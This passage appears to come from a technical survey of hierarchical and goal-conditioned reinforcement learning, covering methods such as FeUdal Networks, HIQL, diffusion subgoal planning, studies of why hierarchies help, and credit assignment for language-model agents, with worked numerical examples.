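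An agent that loses everything after a failure may become too cautious to explore. SSE therefore uses a separate exploration policy, which aims for the final goal, the best-known subgoal or a rarely visited region, each a third of the time. SSE also increases the weight of graph links where the low-level policy often fails, so later routes avoid them.

After training, the agent often needs only one high-level decision to reach a single goal, even from far away. It then relies heavily on the route planner, which needs a known space of possible goals, such as positions on a map. Hwang and colleagues report higher success rates and faster learning than earlier methods. Their strict records could bring back some of the non-stationarity, though, because a subgoal that the agent missed early in training gets the same record as one behind a wall.

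### Directions instead of places

A subgoal can also be a direction. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use two networks, a Manager and a Worker. The Manager turns each observation into a vector z and outputs a direction g of length 1 in the same vector space. The Worker earns a reward if z has recently moved in the directions that the Manager chose:

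r = (1/c) Σ cos(z_t − z_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i = 1 to c

The cosine is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the experiments, c was 10.

If z were the cell number, the only directions in the corridor would be left and right. A Worker that was told to go right from cell 0 and reached cell 2 would have moved in exactly that direction, so the cosine for that command would be 1. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a Worker can more reliably shift the state in some direction than reach an arbitrary place. The same direction can also be useful in many situations. In a diving game, for example, "swim up for air" makes sense almost anywhere under water. But a direction does not specify where to stop, which matters if the goal is cell 4.

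The Manager learns from where the state went. If the return R after a decision is higher than the Manager's estimate V, the update turns g towards the direction in which z actually moved over the next c steps:

change in g ∝ (R − V) × gradient of cos(z_{t+c} − z_t, g)

If the return is lower, the update turns g away from that direction. The update does not use the Worker's individual actions. It assumes that the Worker's movements will come to cluster around the commanded direction, which the Worker's reward encourages. The method relies on fresh experience, so old records are less of a problem, but it needs more data.

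The program does not train the Manager through the Worker's errors, because doing so could turn g into an arbitrary internal signal with no meaning as a direction. However, Vezhnevets and colleagues relax reward hiding by training the Worker to maximise the task's reward plus a weighted bonus for following directions. This gives the Worker some incentive not to follow a direction that would reduce the task's reward.

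"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" reports that its agent did much better than a standard recurrent network on Atari games and three-dimensional memory tasks that require long-term credit assignment. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the Manager, which sets the subgoals, learned directions that pointed to recognisable waypoints.

Nachum and colleagues later tested the main ideas separately on their robot tasks. When they replaced HIRO's distance reward with the directional one, success in the U-shaped corridor fell from 99% to 16%. When they measured subgoals in a learned vector space instead of the raw state, it fell to 0%. They attribute this to the fact that distance in the raw state gives the low level a useful reward from the first step, while distance in a learned space means little until training has shaped that space. This does not conflict with the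 Atari result, because the robot's raw state was a short list of positions and angles, while the Atari agent observed images, where pixel distance would be a poor reward.

### HIQL

The offline method HIQL, from *HIQL* (2023), avoids non-stationarity by training one value function that does not depend on either policy. Its value function V(s,g) uses the lopsided loss from implicit Q-learning, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal:

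target for V(s_t,g) = r + γV(s_{t+1},g)

The program then extracts two policies from V by weighted imitation. The high-level policy learns to predict the state k steps later in the recording, and the low-level policy learns to predict the next action:

- The high-level policy maximises the average of exp(βAʰ) log πʰ(s_{t+k} | s_t, g), where Aʰ = V(s_{t+k},g) − V(s_t,g).
- The low-level policy maximises the average of exp(βAˡ) log πˡ(a_t | s_t, s_{t+k}), where Aˡ = V(s_{t+1},s_{t+k}) − V(s_t,s_{t+k}).

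Each policy copies the recordings but gives more weight to choices that raised the value, and β controls how much more. Every subgoal in training is a state that the recorded behaviour reached k steps later, so the high-level policy is unlikely to propose unreachable subgoals. The low-level policy may still fail to reproduce the recorded behaviour.

HIQL contains the same value function that a flat agent would learn, so the gain comes from the questions that each policy asks of it. Suppose the goal is 50 steps away in a long corridor, with a discount of 0.9 and k = 10. (The table uses the corridor's values. HIQL's reward of −1 per step makes every difference ten times as large but leaves their proportions unchanged.)

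| Choice | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: one good step towards the goal | 0.00515 | 0.00573 | 0.0006 |
| High level: a subgoal ten steps on | 0.00515 | 0.0148 | 0.0096 |
| Low level: one good step towards the subgoal | 0.349 | 0.387 | 0.039 |

An error of 0.005 in the estimates would hide the flat agent's gain, but not the high-level or low-level policy's gain. The high-level policy compares states that are far apart, and the low-level policy compares neighbouring states when the subgoal is close.

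Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, restate HIQL's own analysis of this effect. In their model, the agent stands T steps from its goal on a line, values are undiscounted, and each estimate has a random error proportional to the distance it measures. If σ is the size of the error relative to the distance, a flat agent steps the wrong way with probability

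Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the hierarchical agent, the probability is at most the sum of two such terms, one with T/k in place of T and the other with k. With σ = 0.1, T = 50 and k = 10, the flat agent errs 39% of the time and the hierarchical agent at most 8%.

The advantage shrinks as the goal gets farther away. With T = 1,000 and k = 10, the high-level policy has to choose between a subgoal 990 steps from the goal and one 1,010 steps away, using estimates that are typically off by about 100 steps. It picks the wrong one 44% of the time. Changing k does not help much, because subgoals farther apart are easier to rank but harder to reach. In this model, the agent steps the wrong way at least 44% of the time for any value of k.

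HIQL can represent subgoals as learned vectors or as full states. Zhang and colleagues found that the two versions did about equally well with a four-legged robot in a giant maze. Learned subgoals seem to cause less trouble in HIQL than they did in HIRO, perhaps because HIQL's low-level policy learns from recorded actions and does not have to discover how to move.

### Values that count in longer steps

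Option-aware temporal abstraction (OTA) keeps HIQL's two policies but improves the values that the high level uses. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats n recorded actions as one option and updates the high-level value across the whole stretch:

target for Vʰ(s_t,g) = r(s_{t+n},g) + γVʰ(s_{t+n},g)

Unlike an n-step return, OTA applies only one reward and one discount to each stretch of primitive actions, so its values depend on the number of stretches rather than the number of actions.

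With n = 10, a goal 50 steps away is five stretches away. In the corridor's convention, the starting state's value is 0.9⁵ = 0.590, and reaching a subgoal ten steps closer to the goal raises the value to 0.9⁴ = 0.656. This gain of 0.066 is about seven times HIQL's 0.0096. Value also reaches the starting state through five estimates instead of 50. The paper reports that the resulting values rank states more consistently, and the high-level policy needs only that ranking.

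OTA's stretches come from recorded trajectories, so they include detours, as n-step returns do. The asymmetric loss gives slow stretches less weight but does not remove them. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticizes OTA for using the same stretch length for every state-goal pair. With ten-step stretches, reaching a goal 1,000 steps away still takes a chain of 100 estimates, while a goal five steps away is closer than the length of a single stretch.

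### Spacing subgoals by difficulty

Ke, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, let the distance to the goal determine how far the agent breaks down a trip. Their method estimates the cost D(s,g) of getting from s to g as minus the value, which is roughly the number of steps. It then works backwards from the goal:

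1. The program starts with the final goal as its target.
2. If the estimated cost of reaching the target is below a threshold, the agent heads for it.
3. Otherwise, a planning network proposes an intermediate state, which becomes the new target, and the program returns to step 2. It stops after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

In the corridor, with a threshold of two moves and the goal at cell 8, the planner might propose cell 4 and then cell 2. Cell 2 is within the threshold, so the agent heads there. If the commanded goal were cell 2, the agent would go there directly.

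To train the planner, the program draws candidate states from the recordings and scores each candidate u by the harder half of the trip:

C(u) = max(D(s,u), D(u,g))

The planner learns to imitate the candidates with low scores. For the trip from cell 0 to cell 8, cell 4 scores 4 and cell 2 scores 6. HIQL would rank subgoals at a fixed distance by their value for the final goal, which requires detecting small differences in value when the goal is far away. A planner that looks for any state near the middle can tolerate larger errors.

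Ke and colleagues prove this for a simplified case. Suppose the goal is 1,000 steps away, one candidate lies exactly halfway, and a subgoal is good enough if neither part of the trip exceeds 700 steps. Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimated score then gives a good enough subgoal, as long as every estimate is within 100 steps of the true score. If each round shortens the remaining trip to at most 70% of its length, 13 rounds bring the target within ten steps, compared with seven rounds if each one halved the trip exactly.

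The guarantee requires every candidate's score to be close to correct, so one badly underestimated candidate can still lead to a bad plan. The recordings must also contain states near the middle of the trip. A small error in a subgoal's position can also hurt performance, as it did in Jurgenson and Tamar's spiral corridors. Ke and colleagues present their analysis as an illustration, not a general guarantee, and their theoretical claims concern mazes in particular. They report substantial gains on several long OGBench tasks.

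### Generating subgoals without comparing values

Zhang and colleagues go further and remove values from the choice of subgoal. Their method, Diffusion Subgoal Planning (DSP), trains a generative network on states that occurred k steps later in the recordings. The network starts from random noise w⁰ and moves it step by step towards a plausible subgoal. In training, the program draws a straight line from the noise to a recorded subgoal w¹,

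wⁱ = (1 − i)w⁰ + iw¹, for i from 0 to 1

and the network learns to predict the direction of travel, w¹ − w⁰, from points along the line. It learns one version of this prediction that takes the goal into account and one that ignores it. The difference between them shows how the goal changes the likely subgoals. When the agent acts, the program uses this difference to push the result further towards the goal. A separate low-level policy then carries out the subgoal, as in HIQL.

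In the same simplified model, DSP beats HIQL exactly when its generator picks the wrong direction less often than HIQL's comparison of values does. HIQL picks the wrong direction only 0.3% of the time for a goal 50 steps away, which leaves DSP almost no room to improve, but 44% of the time for a goal 1,000 steps away. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's errors may also grow with distance, especially where the recordings are sparse.

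The DSP paper plots the subgoals of both methods in a giant maze. HIQL's often got stuck or ran into walls, while DSP's followed the passages. The paper reports better results for DSP than for earlier methods on a range of tasks, with the largest gains in mazes. SHARSA lies between the two approaches, since it generates subgoals by imitation and then picks the one with the highest value.

### Several subgoals from one network

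DSP and HIQL give the low-level policy a single subgoal and hide the final goal from it. Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, argue that this makes the low-level policy follow a subgoal blindly even when it is wrong. They instead use one network that receives the state and the final goal, produces several subgoals in sequence, and then produces the primitive action.

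The network starts with the farthest subgoal. If the agent is in cell 0, the goal is cell 8 and subgoals are two moves apart, it might produce codes for cells 6, 4 and 2, followed by the action "right". Each output can use all the earlier ones, so the nearest subgoal, which matters most for the next move, draws on more information than the other subgoals. This order also worked better than the alternatives in Choi and colleagues' tests. The action depends on the final goal as well as the subgoals, so the network may still choose a sensible move when a subgoal is wrong.

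This method needs only a longer sequence to add a level, whereas HAC needs another policy. Training resembles HIQL's. The program takes states at fixed intervals along a recording as the correct subgoals and weights each one by how much it raises a shared value function. Correcting errors in the action can also improve the parts of the network that produce subgoals, which is impossible when the two levels are separate networks.

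Choi and colleagues report better results than strong offline methods in navigation and object-handling tasks. But their subgoals are still a fixed number of steps apart, and the training weights come from a value function learned with one-step updates. A longer chain of subgoals gives the network more guidance on each move, but the value function is still least reliable for the most distant goals.

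## Testing whether the hierarchy helps

A flat agent can in principle act as well as any hierarchical one. When a hierarchy scores higher, as HIRO did on its robot tasks, it must have made learning easier in some way. Researchers have proposed four explanations:

- **Better exploration.** A subgoal keeps the agent moving in one direction for a while. In the corridor, an agent that picks left or right at random for every move needs 72 moves on average to get from cell 0 to cell 8. If it keeps each random choice for four moves, it needs 24.
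- **Shorter credit assignment.** The high-level policy makes two decisions on that trip instead of eight, so value passes through fewer estimates.
- **Easier policy learning.** The value of "go two metres east" may be easier to learn than the value of a particular force at each joint.
- **Reuse across tasks.** A low-level policy that can walk stays useful when the target moves.

### Separating the explanations

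In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Nachum, Tang and colleagues made the first careful attempt to separate the first three explanations for modern hierarchical agents. They used HIRO on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. Ordinary flat agents made almost no progress on any of the tasks, with or without n-step returns.

HIRO normally sets a subgoal every ten steps and trains its high-level policy on ten-step transitions. The researchers varied these two numbers separately. Training on transitions longer than one step was crucial in two tasks, but beyond that the length made no consistent difference. Keeping each subgoal for longer while collecting experience helped in three tasks. But an agent that chose a new subgoal at every step often made progress where flat agents made none, so the length of the high-level actions could not explain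 all of the hierarchical agents' advantage.

Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It drew 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. If high-level actions made policies easier to learn, the shadow agent should have done worse than HIRO on this data. With three-step returns, it roughly matched HIRO in three tasks and fell slightly behind in the fourth.

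The last experiment removed the hierarchy from exploration too. In Explore & Exploit, one flat agent learns to earn the task's reward and another learns to reach randomly chosen positions. Every few steps, the program picks which of them acts, choosing the goal-reaching agent 20% of the time. In Switching Ensemble, five flat agents all learn the task, and the program regularly picks one of them at random. All of these agents learn from three-step returns. The table compares their success rates with HIRO's:

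| Flat agent | U-shaped corridor | Push an obstacle aside | Push a block to a target | Push a block through a maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far below | Far below | Far below | Far below |
| Shadow | Slightly below | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Explore & Exploit | Similar | Similar | Similar | Below |
| Switching Ensemble | Similar | Below | Similar | Similar |

Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the hierarchy's advantage came from exploration. Longer transitions helped training only because they contained multi-step rewards, which a flat agent can also use.

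These flat agents, however, each used more than one policy, with a separate network for each. Explore & Exploit has two policies and Switching Ensemble has five. Performance fell when the researchers merged the networks into one with several outputs. Dividing the work among separate networks therefore seems useful even when no policy directs another. The designers had also supplied floor positions as goals, which gave Explore & Exploit a sensible space to explore.

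### What later work adds

Liu and Jing found that extra options help option-critic even when each lasts one step, which also suggests that exploration is responsible. But exploration cannot explain HIQL's gains, because HIQL learns from fixed recordings. Its advantage comes from comparing values that are easier to tell apart. A hierarchy does not always win offline, however. On the five long tasks reported earlier, the flat method DCRL had a higher average than the hierarchical method SHARSA.

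*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports that, on tasks with difficult credit assignment, the best agent combined a hierarchy with useful rewards for its options. Flat agents got stuck in poor strategies even with additional rewards based on prior knowledge, and a hierarchy trained only on the task's reward did no better than flat agents. The 2019 conclusion may therefore not extend to tasks where exploration is only part of the difficulty.

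The 2019 study also did not test reuse, since each agent learned a single task. *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024) argues that adapting an agent to a new task takes much less training if it can keep its low-level policy than if it has to retrain a whole flat policy. A fair test of this claim needs several tasks and has to count the initial training of the low-level policy.

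### Options that slow learning down

Adding good options can make an agent learn more slowly. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of the four rooms with the goal near a far corner. They kept all the primitive actions and gave the agent four options, each with a perfect policy for reaching one of the doorways from anywhere. This agent learned more slowly than an ordinary Q-learning agent.

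All values start at 0, so the agent chooses at random until it first finds the goal. Whenever it picks an option, it ends up at a doorway at least five steps from the goal. Most cells offer four moves and four options, so five random choices in a row are all moves only one time in 32, and those moves must also go the right way. The odds of reaching the goal shrink exponentially with its distance from the nearest doorway. The corridor agent had the same trouble stopping at cell 4 when its only options ran to the end walls.

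Two changes removed the problem. When the options became available only after 20 episodes, the agent already had some useful values and improved quickly. When the options were unavailable in the goal's room, the agent beat Q-learning from early on, but this required the designer to know where the goal was.

Jong and colleagues also questioned earlier evidence in favour of options. Many methods for discovering options train each option's internal policy by replaying stored experience. When the researchers reproduced this procedure at episode 20, performance improved markedly. A flat agent, which had no options, improved just as much when it replayed its experience at the same point with the same number of updates.

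Another experiment started all values at an upper bound, which encourages the agent to try everything. The options then made no difference, even when one of them led straight to the goal. The agent still had to try every inferior action often enough to learn that it was worse.

Options helped when they replaced primitive actions outside the goal's room. The agent then had to learn about only the four doorways and one room instead of all 104 cells. But this restriction works only if the agent never needs to stop anywhere except a doorway when it is outside the goal's room.

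### When theory predicts a saving

In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Wen, Precup and colleagues worked out when dividing a problem reduces what an agent has to learn. They split the states into blocks, such as rooms. An exit is a state outside a block that the agent can reach from inside it in one move. Two blocks are equivalent if their states can be matched so that every action has the same rewards and transition probabilities.

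Their measure is regret, the total reward that an agent loses while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. They studied an agent that draws a plausible model of the environment before each episode and plans with it. If the planning is exact, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bounds on regret over T episodes grow as

without the block structure: H^(3/2) × |S| × √(|A|T)
with the block structure: H^(3/2) × M√K × √(|A|T)

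Here H bounds the expected length of an episode, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. M is the size of the largest block, including its exits, and K is the number of kinds of block.

Suppose a building has 100 identical rooms, each with 25 cells and four exits. Then |S| = 2,500, M = 29 and K = 1, so the bound is 86 times smaller. If all the rooms were different, K would be 100 and the bound would still be about nine times smaller, because the agent would know that no move could lead beyond the current room and its exits. Both figures compare upper bounds, so actual savings may differ.

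Planning takes less computation when a room has few exits. The program gives each exit a value that stands for everything beyond it, and computes an option for each combination of values. With ten possible values per exit, a room with one exit needs ten combinations, a room with three needs 1,000, and a room with ten needs ten billion. If the agent's starting state and policy always determine which exit it takes, one combination per exit is enough and the resulting plan can be optimal.

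The agent has to know the blocks, and which of them are equivalent, before it starts. The bounds therefore do not account for discovering the structure.

Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, start from a small high-level model whose states are the blocks. They prove that its best policy leads to near-optimal behaviour if the model meets two conditions:

- **Realizability.** For every action in the model, some option achieves nearly the predicted reward and the predicted discounted chance of reaching each neighbouring block. It must do so from every cell where the agent can enter.
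- **Admissibility.** The model never underestimates what an option can achieve.

Realizability alone is not enough, because a model that predicts no reward and no movement would satisfy it. The choice of blocks also matters. In one example, the exit is 11 moves from one entrance and 21 from another. With a discount of 0.95, arrival is worth 0.57 from the first and 0.34 from the second, so no single prediction fits both.

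If the predictions are off by at most α for rewards and β for movements, the loss is at most

[α(1 − γ̄) + βB] / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)]

where B is the number of blocks and γ̄ is the model's own discount. The guarantee weakens quickly. With γ = 0.95, γ̄ = 0.8, ten blocks, perfect reward predictions and β = 0.001, the bound is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is also the highest possible value, so the guarantee is empty.

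Cipollone and colleagues also prove that the model's horizon can be shorter than the original's only if leaving a block takes time and rewards are sparse. If an option can leave some block in one step, or can collect the maximum reward at every step inside a block, γ̄ must equal γ.

### A test procedure

A designer who has trained a hierarchy can locate its weak part by replacing one component at a time:

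| Test | Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Run the low-level policy alone on each subgoal | It often fails | A weak low-level policy, or subgoals in an unsuitable form |
| Replace the high-level policy with a known good one | Success rises sharply | Poor choices of subgoal |
| | Success stays low, although the first test went well | Failures when one subgoal follows another |
| Replace the subgoals with random ones | Success stays the same | A high-level policy that contributes nothing |
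| Train a flat agent with n-step returns and equal compute | It does as well | An unnecessary hierarchy |
| Add the hierarchy's experience to the flat agent's training | It catches up | An advantage in exploration |
| | It still falls behind | An advantage in learning from the same data |
| Count the cost of discovery | It exceeds the later savings | Too little reuse |

The first test should use short trips that a competent agent can complete. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) took subgoals from optimal trajectories and compared two ways of encoding them. The low-level policy succeeded much less often with an encoding taken from the value function, even though that function ranked states well by distance. Success rates also need to be high, because a policy that reaches 90% of its subgoals will complete a chain of ten only 35% of the time if the failures are independent.

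*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* gave HIQL's low-level policy optimal subgoals. The policy performed well, so the paper attributed HIQL's failures on long tasks mainly to the high-level policy, and then to the value estimates behind its choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used true future states from recordings as subgoals in a pushing task, and the agent succeeded 73% of the time. The agent's own planner generated vague subgoals that often did not match any reachable arrangement.

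A sharp rise in this test can also come from a poor match between the two levels. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes this problem in agents whose levels learn separately from fixed data. The high-level policy may set subgoals that its own low-level policy cannot reach but a stronger one could. Giving the same subgoals to a stronger low-level policy would reveal this. The paper addresses the problem by retraining both levels on their successful joint attempts.

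Random subgoals should be about as far away as the learned ones, so that the test measures the choice of subgoal and not its distance. In the corridor, a good high-level policy gets from cell 0 to cell 8 in eight moves, while picking a random direction every four moves takes 24 on average. If learned and random subgoals performed equally well, the task might be too easy, or the low-level policy might be using the final goal and ignoring its subgoals.

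The flat agent should have the same number of environment steps, amount of computation and use of replay as the hierarchical agent, along with any prior knowledge that the hierarchy uses, such as a list of useful positions. Otherwise, the benefit of one of these may be mistaken for a benefit of the hierarchy, as Jong and colleagues showed for replay.

The last test follows Klissarov and colleagues' warning about the resources needed to discover options. Suppose finding the options takes 8 million steps, after which each new task takes 1 million steps instead of the flat agent's 3 million. The hierarchy then breaks even after four tasks. The designer should make the same calculation for computing time, because a method that saves experience may still need more computation.

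## Goals and multi-step actions in language models and other sequence models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. To turn one into an agent, a designer gives it a task in words and lets it write commands, such as web searches. The results join the text, and the model writes its next command. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy of a general-purpose agent as

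a ~ π(· | h, g)

where g is the task and h is the history of observations and actions. This is a goal-conditioned policy with the history in place of the state. The agent needs the history because it sees only part of its environment. A web page, for example, doesn't show which other pages the agent has already tried.

### A sentence as the goal

Hindsight relabelling and LEO need a test for success for every goal. In the corridor, a program can do this by comparing two cell numbers, but a goal like "Find a good present for my sister" has no such test.

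A designer can also choose what counts as one action. *Digi-Q* (2025), which trains agents to operate devices, distinguishes a value function that scores a whole command, such as typing a phrase into a search box, from one that scores a single token. A designer could even treat a whole subtask, such as finding the three cheapest flights, as one action.

A turn is one complete reply by the model. It fits the definition of an option: it can start anywhere, the model's token probabilities are its internal policy, and it ends when the model writes an end marker. But the environment doesn't respond until the turn is over, so the agent gets no new information about it partway through a reply. A robot, by contrast, may slip halfway to cell 4 and have reason to change its plan.

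*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts agent tasks with mathematical reasoning, where each step has a known, certain effect on what comes next. A website or a game can react unpredictably, so an agent that learns from its successes can come to favor actions that worked only by luck, as in the corridor with the risky jump.

### Four jobs for a language model

A language model can also be one component of a hierarchical agent. Klissarov and colleagues survey many such systems, in which the model has one or more of four roles.

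**Proposing subgoals.** In Du et al. (2023), a language model suggests several goals for an agent to practise before it gets its real task. A second network turns each suggestion and the agent's situation into vectors and measures their similarity. The agent earns a reward for the best match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This practice improved later performance on a set of complex goals. Rewarding only the best match limits the harm from a suggestion the agent can't carry out, because it can still earn reward from the others.

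**Judging success.** Pan and colleagues (2024) used a model that reads text and images to judge whether agents had completed tasks on websites and Android phones. Its judgments matched those of a reliable evaluator up to 92.9% of the time. This accuracy may be too low for training an agent that rarely succeeds. If the agent succeeds in 10% of attempts and the judge is wrong 7.1% of the time on successes and failures alike, the judge approves 9.3% of all attempts correctly and 6.4% wrongly, so about 41% of the rewards go to failures.

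Eureka (2024) uses a language model to write several reward functions as code. It gives the model a task, such as spinning a pen to a target orientation, and parts of the simulator's source code. Eureka trains an agent from scratch on each function, then returns the best functions and their training statistics to the model, which writes a new batch. Klissarov and colleagues describe the resulting rewards as better than human-designed ones for complex skills on a variety of robots. The method needs a simulator fast enough for many full training runs, and the reward code can use only quantities that the simulator exposes.

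In MaestroMotif, Klissarov's system for the game NetHack, a language model compares pairs of game observations and picks the one in each pair that better fits a described skill. For each skill, the system fits a reward function to these preferences and uses it to train a policy. The language model also writes code for when each skill can start and stop, and for a high-level policy that combines the skills. On new tasks, the system recombined its skills without further training and did much better than agents trained on each task individually.

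A language model can propose subgoals that sound sensible but are infeasible. In the game Minecraft, a planner might send an agent with a wooden pickaxe to mine iron, even though mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. A language model's general knowledge doesn't include what a particular low-level policy can do, whereas HIQL learns its subgoals from recorded behaviour.

JARVIS-1, a Minecraft agent from 2023, checks its plans both before and during execution. Its planner looks up similar plans that worked before, then simulates its new plan to find mistakes before passing subgoals to the low-level policy. If the game reports an error during execution, the agent stops the subgoal early, and the planner diagnoses the problem and writes a new plan. The simulation can catch the pickaxe mistake if the planner knows the rule, but the agent has to attempt a sound plan to discover that the low-level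 policy isn't skilled enough to follow it.

### Credit for turns and tokens

Language-model agents often receive a single reward at the end of a task. GRPO, a common training method, compares the results of several attempts. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) explains that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, an estimate of how much better than average a choice was. In a successful attempt, a pointless search therefore gets as much credit as the one that found the answer. PPO can give each token its own advantage by using a second network, the critic, to estimate values.

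Suppose an attempt consists of 20 turns of 200 tokens each, and credit fades by 5% with every decision between a choice and the final result. If each turn counts as one decision, the first turn gets 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, of the credit, but if each token counts as one, the first token gets almost none. The designer can turn off the fading, but each token's credit estimate is then affected by the randomness of everything that follows.

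*ATPO* (2026), which trains models for medical dialogue, follows the earlier method ArCHer in describing a conversation as two nested decision processes. The upper one chooses whole replies and the lower one chooses tokens. *ERA* (2025) trains values only at the upper level. It argues that values for single tokens mean little when an agent acts in a physical or simulated world, and that they often make training unstable. However, a single value per turn can't show which part of a reply mattered.

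Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train both kinds of value. Their critic has two outputs, one for the value before a turn and one for the value before each token. The program calculates advantages separately for turns and tokens, then combines them:

A = A_turn + α(A_token − average A_token in that turn)

Suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.3 and its four tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, which average 0.1. With α = 1, the tokens' final advantages are 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. These average 0.3, the same as the turn's advantage, so the token advantages only affect how credit is divided within the turn.

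VETTA completed 95.5% of household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, 76.0% of purchases on a simulated shopping site and 52.2% of tasks in a text-based science environment using a 7-billion-parameter language model. It solved 84.9% of box-pushing puzzles with sparse rewards using a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images as input. Chen and colleagues report that VETTA had a higher overall success rate than token-level PPO, turn-level PPO and methods without a critic on all four benchmarks.

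VETTA's critic keeps only the first two layers of the pretrained network, while the PPO agents it was compared with used all of them. The shallow critic alone improved success, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining turn and token credit. In a separate test with a smaller model, every method had a full-depth critic, and combining turn and token credit still did best on the household and shopping tasks. The reported spreads come from generating answers three times with the same trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

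Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, reach a similar rule, MPO, with a single set of token values. For every turn but the last, they calculate the change

δ_turn = V(start of next turn) − V(start of this turn)

In the last turn, the final reward replaces the next value. Credit then decays once per turn, and a correction within each turn adjusts the tokens' credit around the turn's average, as in VETTA.

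The team chose turns as the main unit after examining 2,048 attempts by one search agent. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's values. This makes sense because new information from the environment arrives only between turns. But the figure comes from one critic in one training run, and the critic's estimates could be wrong.

MPO also changes how training corrects for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the one being trained. PPO uses the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each token, while MPO multiplies these ratios over the whole turn. The MPO paper proves that, for the same limit on policy change, using separate token ratios adds a penalty to the guaranteed improvement, though this compares worst-case guarantees, not actual results. Small changes in the token ratios can make the product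 change a lot. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the turn becomes 7.3 times as likely. HIRO's developers gave up on similar products because they varied too much. MPO clips the ratio, so a turn with a positive advantage stops pushing the policy further once its ratio passes the limit.

The paper reports consistent gains over strong baselines on search, tool-use and automation tasks, with models of 4 and 30 billion parameters.

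### Multi-step actions inside a pretrained model

Better credit assignment doesn't help an agent that never earns a reward, and an agent that explores by varying one token at a time may almost never produce a long sequence that earns one. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for multi-step actions inside a sequence model and let the agent explore by choosing among them.

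The experiments used two environments. In the first, an agent on a 7 × 7 grid with four walls had to step on coloured cells in a certain order. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot did the same on a 4 × 4 grid by controlling its eight joints. Stepping on the wrong colour ended the attempt, and the only reward was 1 for completing the whole sequence. The "tokens" were moves and joint forces rather than words.

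The team first trained a model from scratch on recordings of skilled agents to predict the next action and, to varying degrees, the next observation. The recordings contained no rewards or goal labels. In the grid, the recorded agents visited three pairs of colours in a row, drawn from four possible pairs. The later test required six pairs in a row, and none of the transitions from one pair to the next had occurred in the recordings. The robot's test also used only new transitions between colours.

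The model had learned something about goals anyway. A simple classifier could partly read the agent's current subgoal from the model's internal activations, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers of the grid model. The researchers then trained one matrix U for each subgoal, which changed the activations e as follows:

e ← e + Ue

Switching these matrices on in the right order made the model complete the new, longer sequences at a high rate, and worked best in the middle layers. But a person supplied the subgoal labels and the order.

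To remove the labels, the team froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to steer it:

1. An encoder reads the activations for the whole recording, including later steps, and proposes a short code z̃_t. It needs the later steps because the first moves towards red and green may be identical.
2. A switching unit, which sees only the past, outputs a number β_t between 0 and 1.
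3. The program mixes the proposal with the previous code: z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t)z_{t−1}.
4. A decoder turns z_t into a matrix U_t, which changes the frozen model's activations before it predicts the next action.

Training minimises the sum over all steps of

−ln p(a_t | observations, codes) + α × D_KL

The first term is the error in predicting the recorded action. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from a standard normal distribution, which penalizes the encoder for using information about the future. When β is near 0, the program ignores the new proposal, and the encoder can avoid the penalty by proposing random noise. Sending a new code only when the subgoal changes therefore keeps the loss low. The method did not need a separate penalty for switching, unlike option-critic with a deliberation cost. The learned β stayed close to 0 or 1, and its switches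 matched the true changes of subgoal almost perfectly.

Freezing the model was essential. Training both networks together produced, in most settings, a single switch at the start, so one code covered the whole task. Option-critic can fail in the same way.

Each code now works like an option, with the frozen model as its internal policy and the switching unit as its termination condition. For reinforcement learning, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a policy that depends only on the past. This policy picks a code, the frozen model acts until β passes a threshold, and the policy then picks again. They call this internal RL.

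Token-level training started from the same pretrained model and used a variant of GRPO. The model completed the test sequence about once in a million attempts. In almost every batch of 1,024 attempts, all the rewards, and therefore all the advantages, would be 0, so the model would learn nothing. By comparison, an agent that picked among the grid's four colour pairs at random and carried out each choice perfectly would get six in the right order once in 4,096 attempts.

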